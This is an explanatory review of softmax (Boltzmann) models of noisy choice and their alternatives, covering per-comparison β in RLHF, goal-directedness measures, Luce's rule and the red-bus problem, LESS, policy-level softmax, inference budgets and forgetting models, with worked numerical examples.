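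### A separate β for each comparison

Raters who compare a language model's answers may share a bias, such as preferring a vivid answer to a correct one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β to reduce the influence of such ratings. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the rater's preference reflects a cognitive bias. Then

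β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how abruptly β falls from 1 towards 0 as D passes it.

Suppose four raters compare a correct answer with a biased one, and three prefer the biased one. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward is higher for the biased answer by log 3, or about 1.1. If the judge instead estimates a β of 0.95 for the one correct rating and 0.05 for each of the other three, the best-fitting reward is higher for the correct answer by about 2.5.

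Horter and colleagues simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They trained a reward model on these ratings and fine-tuned a language model against it. The fine-tuned model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. With a fixed β, it was correct about 1.7% of the time for each of the four values they tried. The choice of value made little difference because changing a fixed β only rescales the reward that fits the ratings and cannot change which answer gets the higher reward.

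The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The model gained over 80 percentage points relative to the fixed-β baseline for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong.

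In this method, β represents how much the judge trusts a rating. It is not the rationality of a person who chooses by softmax, because its value depends on which answer the rater chose. In the example, the model gives a probability of 0.92 to a preference for the correct answer and 0.47 to a preference for the biased one. These add up to about 1.4, so they are not the probabilities of two alternatives. The results support using the formula to weight data when the judge is accurate. They do not show how rational real raters are, because Horter and colleagues simulated the ratings.

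### Language models as players

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, treat language models as the noisy agents. They had Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 play three games in which a player's own interest can conflict with the interests of others. In one, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. The reward is a weighted sum of the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between them and an environmental outcome. The researchers fixed the total size of the weights because they could not otherwise distinguish it from β.

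They call β "decision precision" and fit it by MCMC together with the weights and four other departures from optimal play: discounting of the future, a chance of planning only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a rate of lapses, in which the player picks at random. Lapses are equally likely whatever is at stake, whereas under a softmax large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Each choice has only 11 options, so its Z is a short sum.

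The full model predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed optimal play, and better than one that kept the preferences in the model's instructions and fitted only β. Parameters fitted in one game also helped predict choices in another. Predictions got worse when Abels and colleagues fitted the preferences but assumed near-perfect choice and full planning. Because this removed all the departures from optimal play at once, the comparison supports including them together but does not show how much β contributed.

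Abels and colleagues note that a low β could come from poor evaluation of the options or from randomness in choosing among them, and that the model does not distinguish the two. They also say that fitting preferences and behaviour together does not guarantee a unique division between them. For example, a low contribution to the shared fund could reflect selfishness or a failure to plan ahead. The evidence supports reading β as a measure of how closely choices follow the fitted reward, in these games and under this reward formula.

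### People who are still learning

People make more mistakes when they are new to a task. Suppose someone chooses the best of three options in half of their first 20 choices and 80% of the next 20. Fitting β separately gives about 0.7 for the first 20 choices and 2.1 for the next 20. Fitting a single β to all 40 gives about 1.3, which is too high for the first period and too low for the second.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, keep β constant and let the person's estimate of the reward change. The person chooses by softmax on their current estimate, which gradually approaches the true reward. β then represents the noise that remains after learning is complete. The researchers point out that the softmax model is not itself a model of learning or exploration.

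When a person chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, the observer can infer the rewards without computing Z. It records how often the person chooses each option, takes the logarithm of each frequency and divides by β. This gives the rewards up to an additive constant, which the observer fixes by requiring the rewards to add up to a known total. If the options' long-run shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the best option's reward is (log 8)/β higher than each of the others. An observer that assumed half the correct β would infer a difference twice as large.

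Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the observer's total error. One part of this limit is proportional to 1/β divided by the smallest probability of any option. The 1/β factor falls as people become more careful, but the smallest probability shrinks exponentially as β grows. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and long-run choice shares, the two factors together are about 5 at β = 1 and 2,200 at β = 10. A very careful person almost never tries the bad options, so an observer learns little from their choices about how bad those options are.

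A similar difficulty leads to an impossibility result for another kind of learner, whose average loss relative to the best action goes to zero. A softmax learner with a constant β does not meet this condition, because it keeps choosing worse actions some of the time. If a learner always takes the first action, an observer cannot tell whether the learner found it better than the rest or is indifferent, but can still learn which action to recommend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present theory without experiments, so whether real learners have a constant β remains untested.

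### Measuring goal-directedness

A fitted β can also help to determine whether a system is pursuing a given goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. To compute their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, they find the β at which a softmax agent with that goal best predicts the system's actions. The score is the average log-probability of those actions under this agent, minus the average under random choice.

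In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, and the average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for random choice. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an infinite β but a finite score of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the measure allows negative β.

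Fitting β makes the score independent of the scale of the utility. With β fixed at 1, the 80% mouse would score 0.17, but doubling the utilities would change its score to −0.12, as if it were less predictable than a random mouse. When β is fitted, doubling the utilities halves β and the score stays at 0.19. The measure uses β only to find the best prediction, so β has no separate meaning here.

For sequences of decisions, the algorithm repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equation and adjusts β until the model's expected utility matches the system's. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even for an optimal agent, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

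The score depends on what the analyst chooses to measure. If the possible goals include taking particular actions, every deterministic system can get the maximum score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. If the analyst leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that no measure of this kind is objective because each measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

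A low score can also come from a lack of ability. Suppose the mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. If the analyst assumes that it can see the cheese, the mouse scores 0.19, the same as a careless mouse that can see it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with the best it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Random behaviour scores 0 and full effort scores 1, so the mouse with the poor nose scores 1. The analyst has to measure the relevant abilities separately, because fitting β does not measure them.

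## Similar options: when the softmax form itself is wrong

Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. We would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and to split the other half between the two buses. The softmax model instead gives each option a probability of 1/3. All three have the same weight, so Z grows from two weights to three and the car's share falls, although nothing the commuter cares about has changed. With nine such buses, the model predicts the commuter will drive only 10% of the time.

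This follows from Luce's rule, which fixes the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1 whatever other options are available. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), McFadden credits the objection to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960.

The error also affects inference. In an example from *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013), a traveller drives half the time and takes each of two identical buses a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the softmax model fits these frequencies exactly if the car's reward is log 2 higher than each bus's. But if the blue bus stops running, the fitted model predicts that the traveller will drive two-thirds of the time, when they would presumably take the red bus instead and still drive half the time. The softmax assumes that the noise in each option's reward is independent, whereas anything that makes the bus more attractive on a given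 day, such as heavy traffic, affects both buses.

Texts have many near-copies. Pitis considers a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases. The softmax gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the other answer 9%. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes the same point about human feedback. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" lowers the predicted share for "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3.

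### Why another formula for the scores does not help

McFadden shows that replacing the exponential with another function cannot fix this, using the example of a pony and two bicycles of different colours. People choose each option half the time in any pair, so a formula that uses only scores must give all three the same score. It must then give each a probability of 1/3 when all three are available, but people would choose the pony half the time. Any formula that avoids the problem must take into account which options resemble each other.

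In the nested logit, the analyst supplies this information by sorting the options into groups. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) describes the model as two softmax-like choices, first of a group and then of an option within it. In the version Pitis gives, each group has its own constant, the sum of its options' weights, and the group's weight is that constant raised to a power ρ (rho). If every reward is 0, the group containing the two buses has a constant of 2. With ρ = 1, its weight is also 2 and the commuter drives a third of the time, as in the plain softmax. With ρ = 0.5, its weight is 1.41 and the commuter drives 41% of the time. As ρ approaches 0, this share rises toward 50%.

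### Motions and the choice of coordinates

Motions resemble one another to varying degrees, so they rarely fall into clear groups. Suppose a person walks around an obstacle and an observer estimates Z from 100 sampled paths. The gap on the left is wider, so 90 paths go left and ten go right. If all the paths are equally good, the softmax model gives "left" a probability of 90%. This is correct for someone who picks a path at random, but not for someone who first picks a side and then a path.

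Importance sampling can correct for a sampler that goes left too often, but the observer must still decide what counts as an even spread of paths, which depends on the coordinates used to describe them.

For example, suppose a person moves a cup one metre, which can take between one and four seconds. The observer can describe the motion by its duration or by its average speed, which ranges from 0.25 to 1 metre per second. One hypothesis is that the person does not care how long it takes. The other is that they gain a reward of log 3 for finishing in under two seconds, which triples the weight of those motions. The person takes 1.5 seconds.

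| | Described by duration | Described by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Z if the person does not care | 3 | 0.75 |
| Z if the person prefers to be fast | 5 | 1.75 |
| Chance of under two seconds if the person does not care | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Evidence that the person prefers to be fast | 1.8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

Every Z in the table is exact, yet the two columns give different predictions and different inferences. Fast motions take up a third of the range of durations but two-thirds of the range of speeds. Converting a probability density from speed to duration multiplies it by a factor that acts like a prior policy favouring short durations.

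Pitis notes that for continuous actions, the softmax is defined only relative to a reference measure, a rule for how much each region of the option set counts, which the modeller has to supply as an additional input. Soft actor-critic uses ordinary volume in whatever coordinates its designers chose for the actions. A prior policy makes this choice explicit. It also solves the bus problem if it gives the car 1/2 and each bus 1/4, but the modeller has to revise it whenever a new bus appears.

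### LESS: dividing by similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a rule that makes this revision automatically. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each option's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(x) ∝ exp(R(x)) / D(x), with D(x) = the sum of s(x, x′) over all options x′.

The similarity s(x, x′) is largest when x and x′ have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. The width of the bell curve, σ, determines how far apart two motions can be and still count as similar. If ten motions have identical features and resemble nothing else, each gets a tenth of its usual weight, so together they count as one option.

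In the obstacle example, suppose each path has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to any path on the opposite side, and any two paths on the same side have the similarity shown in the table.

| Similarity of paths on the same side | D, left-hand path | D, right-hand path | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain softmax) | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 5.5 | 52% |
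| 1 | 90 | 10 | 50% |

The result therefore depends on σ. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes the sampled motions most probable under a smoothed estimate of their density. As printed, their formula includes each motion's similarity to itself, so the score grows without limit as σ approaches zero, where LESS becomes the plain softmax. Leaving each motion out of its own sum avoids this problem.

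D(x) does not depend on the reward parameters θ, so an observer can compute it once and reuse it for every θ. LESS is a softmax with a prior policy proportional to 1/D(x), so it works with methods that allow a prior policy, except the backward recursion for road maps. That recursion requires the prior for a route to be a product of factors, one for each road, and 1/D(x) is not such a product.

LESS also makes the predictions less dependent on the coordinates of the motion, but they now depend on the feature that defines similarity. In the cup example, if that feature is duration and σ is small, LESS gives a chance of about 1/3 of finishing in under two seconds, whether the observer integrates over duration or speed. If the feature is speed, the chance is about 2/3.

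### How well LESS predicted and inferred

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on 77 people recruited online, who chose among paths drawn on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, which had 37 people, saw two more good paths on the right. The first group's choices fix the relative weights of left and right, so each model predicts the second group's choices without further fitting. The softmax predicted that 23% would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%.

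The observed share differed statistically significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). With 37 people, the standard error of the share is about 8 percentage points, so the data cannot rule out a modest effect from adding similar paths. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths.

Crowding also affects how much an observer learns from a demonstration. In the example with 90 left-hand and ten right-hand paths, suppose the observer compares two hypotheses: the person is indifferent, or the person gains a reward of 1 for passing on the side they chose. Under the softmax, a demonstration on the left favours a preference by only 1.07 to 1, because the preference raises the weights of all 90 left-hand paths and Z grows almost as much as the weight of the chosen path. A demonstration on the right favours a preference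 by 2.3 to 1. Under LESS, if paths on the same side have a similarity of 1, the ratio is 1.46 to 1 in both cases. Bobu and colleagues say that the softmax "under-learns" from demonstrations in crowded regions and "over-learns" from demonstrations in sparse ones.

In the simulations, each model inferred the reward better when it had generated the demonstrations itself. The case for using LESS with real people therefore depends on evidence that people choose as LESS predicts, and that evidence comes mainly from the study of 37 people.

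The team also asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm carrying a coffee mug. They estimated Z from ten random sets of motions and measured how much the inferred posterior varied between sets. With one demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the softmax for sets of 10, 30 and 100 motions, but not for 300 or 1,000. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the softmax was more consistent with small sets. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its inference. They did not know the people's true rewards, so these results do not show which model was more accurate.

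### Mistakes that repeat

The assumption of independent noise can fail when a person's successive choices are similar, as well as when the options are. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the reward, the softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Lowering β cannot represent a habit of taking A, just as it could not represent optimism.

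Laidlaw and Dragan put the softmax over policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where a policy π gives the probability of each action in every state, and J(π) is its expected total reward. The person draws one policy and keeps it, so past actions help to predict later ones.

For example, suppose there are only two routes and two policies, "usually A" and "usually B", and each takes its usual route 90% of the time. "Usually B" earns more, and at the assumed β it is nine times as probable as "usually A". The chance of route A on the first day is then 18%. After one day on route A, the two policies are equally probable and the chance rises to 50%. After four days on route A, it is nearly 90%. A softmax over daily choices with the same starting probability would stay at 18%.

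Z is now an integral over all policies. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn random vectors into policies whose distribution has a low KL divergence from the softmax over policies. As with language models, training does not need log Z. It maximises the entropy of the distribution over policies plus β times the expected reward. They estimate the entropy with a discriminator, much as in adversarial imitation.

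Predictions here also depend on the base distribution over policies. A policy that mixes actions evenly in every state usually does not describe a person with habits, so Laidlaw and Dragan chose a base distribution that favours nearly deterministic policies. Their predictions of people's behaviour were less accurate with a more even base distribution.

One test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchen layouts, the softmax model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model had no human training data, but it did nearly as well as a network trained to copy other human players. It adapted during a single game of about three minutes.

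This comparison probably overstates the gain, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those actions, the softmax predicted people better, although still worse than the policy model did. They also set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. A fitted β would have matched the data it was fitted to at least as well as random guessing, because the softmax at β = 0 is random guessing.

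Laidlaw and Dragan then trained artificial partners to cooperate with each model of a player. Partners trained on the policy model did better in all three layouts when paired with a simulated human. Giving these partners a memory of the player's past actions made little difference, which is surprising because the model's main advantage is that it uses past actions to predict future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train.

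### A limit on computation in place of β

Some mistakes happen because the best option is hard to find. In the softmax model, an action's probability depends on its true value, no matter how much planning it takes to work out that value. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. An observer who ignores this difficulty may conclude that the person's preferences have changed.

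Their model replaces β with a budget b, the number of steps for which the agent searches before acting:

P(action) = the sum over b of P(b) × P(action | search stopped after b steps).

The observer infers the probabilities of the budgets along with the reward. The method uses search algorithms that can return an answer after any step, so one long search gives the predictions for every budget b up to its length.

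Jacob and colleagues tried this on simulated agents in mazes, on people describing colours to a partner, and on human chess games. In the colour and chess tests, they fitted separate parameters for different groups of players or games. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Fitted alternative | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, next move | 20 | 44 |
| Colour meant, grouped by players' skill | 83.9 | 84.0 |
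| Colour meant, grouped by difficulty | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess move, grouped by player's rating | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess move, grouped by time limit | 43.61 | 44.15 |

Jacob and colleagues compare their budget model with a softmax with a fitted β for the mazes and colours. For chess, they compare it with a model that fits how widely the search explores, so the chess results do not show an advantage over the softmax. The large gain in the mazes comes from agents they simulated with the budget model itself. For the colours, which use data from real people, the budget model and the softmax are almost equal, and a listener who takes every description literally gets 83.3%.

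The inferred budgets were easier to interpret than β. In the mazes, the budget model recovered the true search depths of five agents almost perfectly, while the softmax gave all five about the same β. In chess, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

### A limit on memory

People also act on beliefs that have become wrong because they forgot something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that plans well but whose memories decay. In the paper's test, the agent looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. At each step, it forgets each sighting with a fixed probability, the forgetting rate.

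With a forgetting rate of 0, the agent looks once and goes straight to the goal. At a rate of 0.4, it has only an 8% chance of remembering a single sighting after five steps, so it looks several times before it leaves. At 0.7 it sometimes turns back to check again, and at 1 it guesses without looking. Repeated looking is a sensible response to forgetting, but an observer who assumes perfect memory would treat it as noise and estimate a lower β. A low β would predict aimless movement instead of repeated looking.

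The observer's program infers the forgetting rate by simulating many possible memories for each candidate rate. After each action, it gives more weight to the memories and rates that made the action likely. The likelihood is still a softmax over four directions and staying put, so its Z has five terms. By step 45, 90% of the initial error was gone, and after 100 steps the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true rate.

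The agents were simulated and followed the model exactly, and the observer knew both the environment and the form of the forgetting. Zhu, Katt and Kaski say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. They measured how well an observer can recover the forgetting rate, but did not compare the model's predictions of human behaviour with those of a softmax.

They also trained an assistant to use the inferred rate. It left simulated users alone if they had good memories, gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and mostly told the most forgetful ones what to do, since they would soon forget a reminder. The assistant could not have chosen between these kinds of help using a single β.

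### The case for keeping the softmax

McFadden knew about the bicycle problem but still found the softmax particularly appealing in applications, because it is easy to compute and consistent with a population of people who each choose what they like best. The most flexible alternative at the time gave similar options correlated, normally distributed noise. Its choice probabilities had no convenient formula, and McFadden judged it impractical for more than four options with the standard fitting methods of 1976.

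The newer alternatives still use the softmax. LESS changes its prior policy, Laidlaw and Dragan apply it to policies, and the maze and memory models use it for the final choice of action. These alternatives also need extra information, such as which features make motions similar, how the agent searches or how it forgets. If this information is wrong, a plain softmax with a fitted β may do just as well, as it did in the colour game.

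Similar options do little harm as long as the option set stays the same. An observer who always sees one car and two buses can predict the commuter's choice probabilities perfectly with a softmax, even though the fitted reward for the car is too high. Errors arise when someone uses that reward to predict choices from a different set, or treats it as a measure of what the commuter values.

Luce's rule is also useful when options are distinct, because a designer can add or remove actions without readjusting the odds between the others. Pitis suggests testing whether the log-odds of two actions change when other actions become available. For the commuter, the odds of car against red bus double when the blue bus arrives, so the softmax fails the test.
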